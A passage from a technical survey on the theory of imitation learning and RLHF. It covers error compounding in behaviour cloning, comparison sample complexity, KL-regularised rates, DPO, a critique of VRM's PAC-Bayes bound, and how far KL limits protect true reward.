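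The core of the proof is a pair of two-dimensional systems with different experts. The demonstrations show motion in only one direction, where the two look identical. Copying the expert in that direction cancels an interaction that had helped to keep the first system stable. The learner must now also react correctly to errors in the other direction, which the expert never makes. If $a$ is the strength of that reaction, then at one setting of their construction an error grows at each step by a factor of

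$$|1.5+a|\ \text{in the first system},\qquad|a-0.875|\ \text{in the second}.$$

The first requires $a$ below $-0.5$ and the second requires $a$ above $-0.125$. The best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, gives a growth factor of about 1.19 in both, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 5 after 50 steps. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert.

In simulations of such a system, the learner's error on held-out expert data fell throughout training while its error in deployment rose. Random actions did better in the long run than any of the trained policies. If the system is unstable without the expert, the error can even double with every decision, and no algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert can prevent this, whatever kind of policy it returns.

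These worst cases depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could search only among policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned policy keeps the system stable, its extra cost is at most $\frac{C}{1-\rho}(2+L)$ times its average error on the expert's data, summed over the episode, where $L$ limits how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the state. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=1$, the factor is 30 at any horizon. But the learner can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether its policy keeps the system stable.

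### Rounding the actions

Many robot models developed from language models round each action to one of a finite set of values. This lets them train with log-loss, but more demonstrations don't remove the rounding error. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) assume that the dynamics are stable around the expert's path and that the rounded expert chooses similar actions in similar states. They show that the regret then has the usual statistical term plus a rounding term that grows only polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially.

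The method of rounding matters too. Dividing each action's range into equal bins limits the error for every action. A learned code can have a smaller average error on the expert's data but still map two nearly identical states to very different actions, which violates the second condition. Cao and Xie also describe a method that adds a learned model of the dynamics and does not require this smoothness.

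### Stability from the data or from the controller

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works without knowledge of the physics if the expert stabilises the system and the states visited in the demonstrations are spread out smoothly in all directions. The extra loss then grows only linearly with the horizon.

Robotics teams can create this variety on purpose by adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during recording. The noise pushes the system off course, and the recordings then show how the expert responds. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, even if the system is unstable without the expert. It gives the main benefit of DAgger without repeated rounds of questions to the expert. On HalfCheetah,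 a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as the interactive methods, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable.

If the system is stable on its own, the expert's data don't need to be changed. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy only needs to predict a sufficiently long sequence of actions and execute it without observing the state in between, which roboticists call action chunking. The learned policy then reacts to the state less often and has fewer opportunities to amplify its own errors. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, which makes the combined system stable. *Physical AI* lists chunk length among the things to examine when an imitation policy fails.

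Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, achieve stability by having the policy output short sequences of simple feedback controllers, each of which holds the robot near the planned path. A generative model, such as a diffusion model, learns the distribution of these sequences. The expert's actions can therefore be random and depend on its earlier choices, and it can pass an obstacle on either side. The expert's own behaviour need not be stable, but the method needs a way to compute stabilising controllers around each recorded demonstration, for example from a simulator.

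A sudden switch between passing on the left and on the right would still be a problem, because two almost identical states would lead to opposite actions. Block and colleagues smooth the transition by adding noise to the recorded states during training and, unusually, adding the same noise again when the robot acts. The probabilities of going left and right then change gradually with the state, and the robot still picks one side instead of steering down the middle.

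In a simulated quadrotor task, a policy trained this way on one demonstration with strong noise outperformed a policy trained on ten demonstrations without controllers or noise, although its results varied widely between training runs. The guarantee itself is far from practical. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, it limits the probability that the robot strays from the expert by more than $\varepsilon$ to a constant times

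$$H\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h,$$

where $w_h$ is the average distance between the expert's and the learner's action distributions at step $h$. Even with that constant set to 1 and the best choice of $\varepsilon$, a 10% limit at a horizon of 100 would require each $w_h$ to be about $10^{-10}$.

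## How many comparisons does preference learning need?

A demonstration shows the learner what to do, whereas a comparison shows only which of two responses someone prefers. If the hidden reward depends on $d$ weights, the number of comparisons needed to keep the policy's loss of reward below $\varepsilon$ grows like $d/\varepsilon^2$. The usual KL penalty for departing from the reference policy, with weight $\beta$, can reduce this to about $d/(\beta\varepsilon)$, but $\varepsilon$ then measures loss in the penalised objective instead of loss of reward. Both figures apply when the compared responses represent what a good policy would do.

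### Estimating a linear reward

The standard result comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The paper assumes that the reward is $r(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. In a language model, the features could be the activations just before the last layer, with all earlier layers frozen.

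Let $u_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^*\cdot u_i)$. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$, whose error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ we can measure by

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta\cdot u_i)^2.$$

This is the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences on the pairs in the data.

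The proof sets the curvature of the log loss against its noise. For a pair whose rewards differ by $z$, the curvature is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest value this can take. Moving the weights from $\theta^*$ by $\Delta$ then raises the average loss by at least $\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ above its tangent at $\theta^*$. The tangent isn't flat, because the labels are random, but its slope averages zero over samples and has a typical size of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Since $\hat\theta$ fits the data at least as well as $\theta^*$ does, the curvature term cannot exceed the slope times $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

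$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le\frac C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$.

The factor $\gamma$ is 0.25 if all responses are equally good, 0.105 if rewards differ by up to 2, and 0.0066 if they differ by up to 5. A nearly unanimous comparison shows that the difference is large but not how large. (The printed lemma computes $\gamma$ from half the largest possible difference, but the proof supports only the full difference.)

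For large samples, standard maximum likelihood theory gives a sharper bound of $\sqrt{d/(\gamma n)}$ on the typical error. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons and reward differences of up to 2, the bound is about 0.31.

This is an average over the compared pairs, so it can be small even when the errors in rare features are large. If the two responses differ in whether they cite a source in only ten of the 100,000 pairs, the estimated value of citing sources depends on those ten labels.

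Labellers often rank $K$ responses instead of comparing two. OpenAI's InstructGPT project split each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fitted the reward model to them. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, but that using the likelihood of the whole ranking gives a smaller variance in large samples. In both theorems $n$ is the number of rankings, so a ranking of four responses counts once, although it yields six pairs.

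People can also compare whole trajectories of a robot. The reward is then a sum over $H$ steps, so the largest possible difference in reward grows with $H$, and $\gamma$ can shrink exponentially in $H$. For rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, Zhu and colleagues' bound has an extra term that does not vanish as $n$ grows.

### A greedy policy that more data do not help

An accurate reward on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, four responses and true weights of $-1$ and $0.1$ on two features:

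| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Labellers compare A with B $n-1$ times, which gives an accurate estimate of the second weight. They compare B with C only once, so the first weight depends entirely on that label. If B wins, which happens with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx27\%$, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as it is allowed to be. A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then chooses A and loses 1 point compared with D. The average loss is therefore about 0.27 for large $n$, and further comparisons of A with B don't remove it. The theorem's lower bound on this loss is 0.1.

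A pessimistic learner avoids this by scoring each policy with the lowest reward that is consistent with the data. If $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector, $\Sigma$ the average of $u_iu_i^\top$ and $f$ the error bound above, the score is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot\phi_\pi-f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi_\pi\big\|.$$

For A, the penalty does not shrink as $n$ grows, because the share of comparisons that involve the first feature falls as $1/n$. For D, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the learner eventually chooses D. Although D never appears in the data, the learner can estimate the value of D's one feature from the comparisons of A with B. This inference relies on the reward being linear.

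The proof that pessimism works splits the loss into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises the score, and the third is at most zero because the score is a lower limit on the reward. Only the uncertainty about the best policy remains, so the data need to cover that policy but not every policy the learner might have chosen. If $\Lambda=\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi_{\pi^*}\|$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy, the loss is at most of order $\frac{\Lambda}{\gamma}\sqrt{d/n}$. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on every problem with that coverage.

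Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so we can first subtract any fixed vector from all the features. Zhu and colleagues recommend subtracting the most common feature vector in the data, which usually makes $\Lambda$ smaller.

This algorithm needs a confidence region for the weights, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in RLHF as a rough substitute, because it also discourages responses that are rare in the data.

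### Why the KL penalty can give a faster rate

The KL penalty also changes how errors in the reward affect the objective. Let $J_\beta$ be the penalised objective of RLHF, with the true reward $r^*$ in place of the learned one. Substituting its optimum, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{r^*/\beta}$, into the objective shows that any policy $\hat\pi$ falls short by exactly

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

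If $\hat\pi$ is the optimum for an estimated reward $\hat r$, the two policies differ only through the error $e=\hat r-r^*$. For small errors, the right-hand side is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\,e(x,y)\big].$$

The loss is proportional to the square of the reward error. Since the error itself shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks as $1/n$.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this that doesn't require small errors. Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the average size of the reward error, which gives only a $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

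The fast rate applies to the penalised objective and not to the reward. Suppose one of two responses is better by 1, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta=1$. If the reward model underestimates the difference, the losses relative to $\pi^*$ are as follows:

| Underestimate | Loss in penalised objective | Loss in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0020 |

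A tenfold smaller error reduces the loss in the objective a hundredfold but the loss in reward only tenfold. The policy with the underestimate earns less reward but incurs a smaller penalty, and the two changes nearly cancel in the objective. Even with a perfect reward model, $\pi^*$ chooses the worse response 27% of the time and earns 0.27 less reward than a policy that always chooses the better one.

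Lowering $\beta$ reduces that loss but makes the policy more sensitive to reward errors. Suppose the loss in the objective is at most $c/(\beta n)$, and let $K$ be the KL divergence from the reference policy of some policy we want to match. The loss in reward compared with that policy is then at most

$$\beta K+\frac{c}{\beta n},$$

which is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{c/(Kn)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{cK/n}$. For reward itself, this argument gives the slow rate again.

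### How many comparisons the fast rate takes

Zhao and colleagues replace the $d$ features with a general class of rewards that contains the true one. Its size enters through $\log N$, where $N$ is roughly the number of distinguishable rewards in the class. They prove that for some problems every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

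comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The first term is smaller only when $\varepsilon<\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a target of 0.01 takes about $1{,}000\log N$ comparisons instead of $10{,}000\log N$, up to constants. With $\beta=0.01$ the fast rate brings no saving at that target.

Their algorithm nearly attains this limit by collecting comparisons in two stages. In the first stage, it collects comparisons of responses from the reference policy, fits a reward model to them and computes the optimal policy for that model. In the second, it collects comparisons of the new policy's responses and refits the reward model to the comparisons from both stages. Let $D^2$ be the largest possible ratio of the squared reward error on a single response to the average squared error under the reference policy. The first stage needs about $D^2/\beta^2$ comparisons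 and the second about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, each multiplied by $\log N$ and by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

With $D^2=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first stage needs 10,000 comparisons and the second needs 1,000, before multiplying by those shared factors. If the coverage factor multiplied the accuracy term, as in typical earlier bounds, the total would be 100,000. The second stage saves comparisons because it tests the reward model on responses close to those the final policy will write. Data collected only from the reference policy protect less against reward errors once the policy has moved away from it.

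A later paper, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025), shows that with a KL penalty, a fixed data set must cover the optimal policy to achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, and that this coverage is sufficient. The paper uses a pessimistic algorithm and extends the results to comparisons. If the penalty is a more strongly curved divergence, such as chi-squared, the bound no longer depends on coverage.

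*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the best achievable loss, up to logarithmic factors, for every $\beta$ in problems with finitely many prompts and responses. It assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards, not comparisons. Let $M$ be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the largest ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best achievable loss is then the smaller of $M/(\beta n)$ and $\sqrt{M/n}$. With $M=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, that is 0.01 at $\beta=1$ and 0.1 for any $\beta$ of 0.1 or less.

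Zhao, Ji and colleagues find the same pattern when the penalty is the reference policy's divergence from the new policy, instead of the reverse (*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, 2026).

### Greedy learning and preferences without a reward

Some preferences cannot be represented by a reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, no three scores can reproduce those choices. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also studies a general model that assigns every pair its own probability. The goal is a policy whose responses are preferred as often as possible against the strongest opponent, with a KL penalty on both policies for departing from a reference policy. This game has a unique equilibrium. In the example, if the reference policy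 gives the three responses equal probability, so does the equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues obtain a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for this model without any pessimism. The learner fits the preference probabilities by maximum likelihood and uses the corresponding equilibrium policy directly. The same approach works under Bradley-Terry. With scores between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal satisfies

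$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy therefore cannot concentrate on a response that the reference policy almost never produces, and data from the reference policy always provide some coverage. But the bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

This is consistent with the example in which the greedy policy fails. Suppose the reference policy in that example writes A and B about equally often and almost never C or D. At $\beta=1$ the penalised optimum also chooses between A and B, picking A 52% of the time. A greedy learner finds that policy easily, but the policy's reward is about 1.05 below D's.

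When labels arrive during training, a learner can also explore by favouring responses whose value is uncertain. Bounds for such methods usually contain the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier cases can still mispredict a new one. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) replaces this factor, for greedy learning, with one that is exponential in $1/\beta$ and equals $e^{2/\beta}$ when the learner observes rewards. If the eluder dimension is 1,000, the greedy bound is smaller when $\beta$ is above about 0.29, ignoring constants and logarithms. With weaker penalties, the exploring method has the better guarantee. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't establish which method would need fewer labels in practice.

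### What changes with DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, but in the linear case it gives the same result as methods that do. Consider policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$. The reward that DPO attributes to a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which equals $\beta\theta\cdot\phi$ plus a constant for each prompt. With $w=\beta\theta$, the DPO loss is the log loss of a linear reward model with weights $w$. If both methods reach their optimum under the same constraints on the weights, they return the same policy, so the estimation rate above applies to both.

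The methods can differ when the policy and the reward have different numbers of parameters. Nika and colleagues (2024) compare them for linear rewards and log-linear policies, first assuming exact optimisation. In their bounds, the comparison depends on both parameter counts, the sample size and $\beta$.

As Zhao and colleagues point out, developers can also limit extreme rewards by clipping or normalising a reward model's output, whereas nothing in DPO limits the log ratio. If each pair in a data set has only one label, a sufficiently flexible policy can fit every label perfectly and always reduce the loss further by making the log ratios larger. The loss then has no minimum, so the result depends on when training stops.

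This makes it reasonable to analyse a finite number of training steps, as *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* does. That paper studies how the error depends on both the number of samples and the number of different values in the data. If 100,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 50 values that share no features, each value has only 2,000 comparisons. Im and Li (2026) extend the finite-step approach to mislabelled and uncertain comparisons, for DPO and related losses.

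Mislabelling increases the number of comparisons needed. The Bradley-Terry model already allows people to choose the worse response sometimes. If a recording error also flips each label with probability $q$, a true preference probability $p$ becomes $q+(1-2q)p$, and its distance from one half shrinks by the factor $1-2q$. When the two responses are close in quality, finding out which one people prefer takes about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flipped labels, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. More data will not correct the estimated size of the quality difference unless the model allows for the flips.

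Results on Reward-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs used in *VRM*, give some evidence of how DPO's implied rewards generalise. The implied rewards ranked 96% of ordinary chat pairs correctly, compared with 94% for a standard reward model. They did much worse than the reward model on hard chat pairs (54% against 93%) and reasoning pairs (57% against 87%). The models may have had different starting points, so these gaps may not be due to the methods alone. A DPO variant that selects its training pairs scored 85% on hard chat and 82% on reasoning, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in implied rewards.

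### A bound that counts prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse the policy optimisation instead of the reward model. They again assume linear rewards and policies of the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, and set $\beta=1$. Their argument uses algorithmic stability, the idea that if replacing one training case barely changes the learned policy's objective on any prompt, the policy cannot have overfitted much. They show a loss in the penalised objective of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

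In this theorem $n$ is the number of prompts, and the learner has access to the true reward of every response. It therefore doesn't say how many human labels are needed. Another of their theorems makes the difference clear. If the prompts cover all feature directions, then beyond a certain finite $n$ the only stationary point of training, within the bounded region they consider, is exactly $\theta^*$. This happens because the gradient is

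$$V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features of the policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient contains no label noise, so it vanishes only at $\theta^*$ if the covariance matrix is invertible. With noisy comparisons, by contrast, an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ remains at every finite $n$.

The $1/\sqrt n$ bound covers the more realistic case in which the prompts miss some directions. It assumes feature coverage, meaning that every possible feature vector lies within a distance of order $1/n$ of the directions that the training prompts cover. The bound still depends on the number of covered directions, although Li and colleagues call it dimension-free, because its constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$. If feature vectors have length at most $C$ and the prompts cover $k$ directions,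 the eigenvalues sum to at most $C^2$, so the smallest positive one is at most $C^2/k$. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

For actual training runs, the bound has an extra term of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps of gradient ascent, or $T^{-1/8}$ if each step uses one random prompt. Shrinking this term to $1/\sqrt n$ takes on the order of $n^2$ or $n^4$ steps, respectively. With $n = 10{,}000$ prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps. The experiments are simulations, and those testing the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, which use 24 and 32 features, agree with it.

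Li and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that RLHF can generalise from a limited number of prompts if feedback on the responses is exact and unlimited. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that RLHF can generalise from limited feedback. An automatic checker comes closer to providing exact, unlimited feedback than human labellers do.

### A PAC-Bayes bound over hidden variables

*VRM* does count labelled comparisons, but its bound has a different problem. The reward model has two kinds of hidden variables. For each prompt, a network outputs a distribution over the importance of several objectives, such as safety and helpfulness. For each response, another network outputs a Gaussian distribution over features such as coherence. A third network computes the reward from these variables.

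For $N$ comparisons, the paper states that the rate of wrongly ranked new pairs is at most

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{KL}_i+\log\frac1\delta+\frac52\log N+8}{2N-1}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the rate on the training pairs and $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the divergence of the hidden variables' distribution for pair $i$ from a fixed prior.

This KL divergence compares distributions over the hidden variables, not over the network weights. The proof relies on McAllester's theorem, which requires a single posterior over predictors that applies to both training inputs and new ones. *VRM* has a separate distribution for each input, and the distribution for a new input depends on network weights fitted to the training sample. The proof applies the theorem to one posterior and introduces the sum over examples only in its last line.

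A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Suppose each response has one hidden number with a standard Gaussian prior, and a higher number means a higher reward. On the training pairs, the network gives this number a mean of 0.5 for the preferred response and $-0.5$ for the other, with unit variance. It misranks 24% of the pairs, and the KL divergence from the prior is 0.25 nats per pair, so for large $N$ the stated bound is about 59%. If the network swaps these means on all other pairs, its error on new data is 76%, which exceeds the bound.

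Even where the bound holds, it can never guarantee better than random guessing. Under the prior, the hidden variables of the two responses are interchangeable, so the model misranks at least half of the pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, moving away from the prior can reduce the error on pair $i$ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_i/2}$. Averaging over the sample gives

$$\hat R\ge\frac12-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\mathrm{KL}_i}{2N}},$$

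and the square root in the bound is larger than the one subtracted here. The stated limit on the error is therefore always above 50%.

*VIB is Half Bayes* (2020) discusses a similar objective for training classifiers, which also penalises the KL divergence of each input's hidden representation. It finds that this penalty accounts for only part of the randomness in the data, and that a valid bound on the true error requires a second PAC-Bayes step.

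*VRM*'s measured accuracy is better evidence for the method than its theorem is. The method ranked 85% of Reward-Bench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 77% for an ordinary reward model, and also did better in the other three categories. However, its training labels came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how many human comparisons the method would need.

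## Does staying close to the reference policy protect the true reward?

Staying close to the reference policy protects the true reward only loosely. The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the average true reward can fall, but for a reward between 0 and 1 this limit is vacuous once the policy is 2 nats from the reference policy. Sampling 64 responses and keeping the best-scored one already moves the policy further than that. The chi-squared divergence is a better indicator of how much damage a reward model's errors can do, because it gives much more weight to responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

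### Two KL divergences that can disagree

The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound compares distributions over policies, and it loosens the bound to account for choosing a policy after seeing the data. RLHF uses a KL between distributions over responses to limit how far the policy's behaviour drifts from the reference policy. Either KL can be small while the other is large.

Suppose a learner can return only the reference policy or a policy that always answers with one fixed sentence, to which the reference policy gives probability $e^{-50}$. If the prior gives each policy half its weight and the learner picks the fixed sentence, the PAC-Bayes divergence from the prior is $\log2\approx0.69$ nats, while the RLHF divergence from the reference policy is 50 nats. With only two options, the learner could hardly have overfitted, but the reward model's training data may contain nothing like that sentence.

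Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, gives the opposite case. The network still computes the same function, so the RLHF divergence is zero. If each unit has 1,000 weights, and the corresponding weights differ by 0.1, the swap moves the parameters by a squared distance of 20. The PAC-Bayes divergence between Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 0.1, centred on the old and new parameters, is then 1,000 nats.

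### Three sources of error in an RLHF score

Both divergences appear in the work of Tang and colleagues. Suppose a developer tests a fixed policy on $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, and averages the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the log ratio $\ell$, clipped to $[-\tau,\tau]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result differs from the true objective by at most

$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{A\,\varepsilon}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

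$\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it was trained on, and $A$ is an amplification factor that accounts for the shift to new prompts and responses. The last term is $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes.

To derive the reward-shift term, let $w$ be the ratio of a prompt-response pair's probability in deployment to its probability in the labelled data, and let $e$ be the reward model's error on that pair. The average error in deployment equals the average of $we$ over the labelled data. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

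$$\big|\mathbb E[we]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E[e^2]}=A\,\varepsilon,\qquad A=\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the deployment distribution from the labelled one.

The effects of changes in prompts and changes in responses multiply. If half of users' prompts are about programming but only a tenth of the labelled ones were, the change in prompts contributes a factor of 1.67. If the policy's drift contributes a factor of 3, $A$ is at most their product, 5.

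Suppose $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$, $A=5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, with 10,000 prompts and four responses per prompt. For the clipping term, assume that 4% of log ratios exceed the threshold, by 5 on average.

| Source of error | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.04 | More prompts |
| Reward shift | 0.50 | A more accurate reward model, or labels on responses like the policy's own |
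| Clipping | 0.01 | A higher threshold |

A million prompts would reduce the sampling error to 0.004, but the total would still be above 0.5 for a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

The developer cannot compute the largest term, because nobody observes the true reward. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons do not normally reveal $\varepsilon$. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal it either, since a reward model that scores every response 0.1 too high has $\varepsilon=0.1$ but predicts every comparison perfectly.

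### Choosing a checkpoint, a threshold and a number of responses

If the developer uses the same prompts to choose the policy, the PAC-Bayes version of the bound applies. It replaces $\log(4/\delta)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(8/\delta)$ and averages the other two terms over the posterior. The complexity price therefore affects only the sampling error. Choosing among 1,000 checkpoints adds $\log1000$ and raises the sampling error from 0.04 to 0.07. (For general posteriors, the standard proof would also add a term of order $\log\sqrt n$, which the published formula lacks.)

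Tang and colleagues model the last phase of gradient descent as random motion around an optimum, which gives a Gaussian posterior over the parameters. If each of a million parameters contributed just 0.1 nats, the KL divergence would be 100,000 nats and the sampling error would be 6.7. Reward shift is the dominant term only if the developer chooses among few policies or tests the finished policy on fresh prompts.

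The bound also suggests how much to clip. In the example, the two square roots add to 0.022. Raising $\tau$ by one unit adds $2\beta\times0.022$ to the sampling error and subtracts $\beta$ times the share of responses above the threshold from the clipping error. The two effects balance when that share is 4.4%, whatever $\beta$ is. With more prompts, the best share is smaller. Setting the threshold from the test data breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed $\tau$, so Tang and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic.

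If every response costs the same, one response per prompt is best. Spreading the example's 40,000 responses over 40,000 prompts would reduce the sampling error from 0.044 to 0.030. But a language model has to process a prompt only once, however many responses it then writes. The bound is smallest at

$$K=\left(\frac{\text{cost of processing a prompt}}{\text{cost of writing a response}}\right)^{2/3},$$

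or at $K=1$ if this is smaller. For a long document that costs eight times as much to read as a summary costs to write, four summaries per document are best. These savings are small compared with the reward shift, which neither rule affects.

### How much reward a KL budget can buy

The change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof also applies to responses. Let $\mu$ be the average reward under the reference policy, and assume that the reward is $\sigma$-subgaussian there, which means that $\log\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{t(r-\mu)}]\le t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$. For any policy $\pi$ and any $t>0$,

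$$t\,\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mu\big)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mu\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Mroueh (2024; later version with Nitsure) used this limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to explain why measured reward gains grow like the square root of the KL divergence. No training algorithm can exceed the limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how $\pi$ was obtained. If the reward's tails are somewhat heavier than Gaussian, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

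The limit is attainable. With a Gaussian reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, which is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the optimal policy that holds for any reward distribution:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mu=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)\big].$$

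The formula follows from substituting $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=r/\beta-\log Z$ into both divergences and adding them, which cancels $\log Z$. Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The Gaussian case shows that the formula is compatible with the square-root law, although they present it as disproving that law.

The same inequality, applied to the negative of the true reward, shows that the average true reward can fall by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A reward between 0 and 1 has $\sigma\le1/2$, so it can fall by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at 2 nats. Guaranteeing a fall of at most 0.1 requires a divergence from the reference policy of at most 0.02 nats, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

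The inequality also applies to the reward model's error. If the error is $\sigma_e$-subgaussian under the reference policy, its average can rise by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A developer who knew $\sigma_e$ could subtract this amount from the measured gain in learned reward to get a lower bound on the true gain. But $\sigma_e$ depends on rare, large errors, which are the hardest to measure.

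### The best of 64 responses

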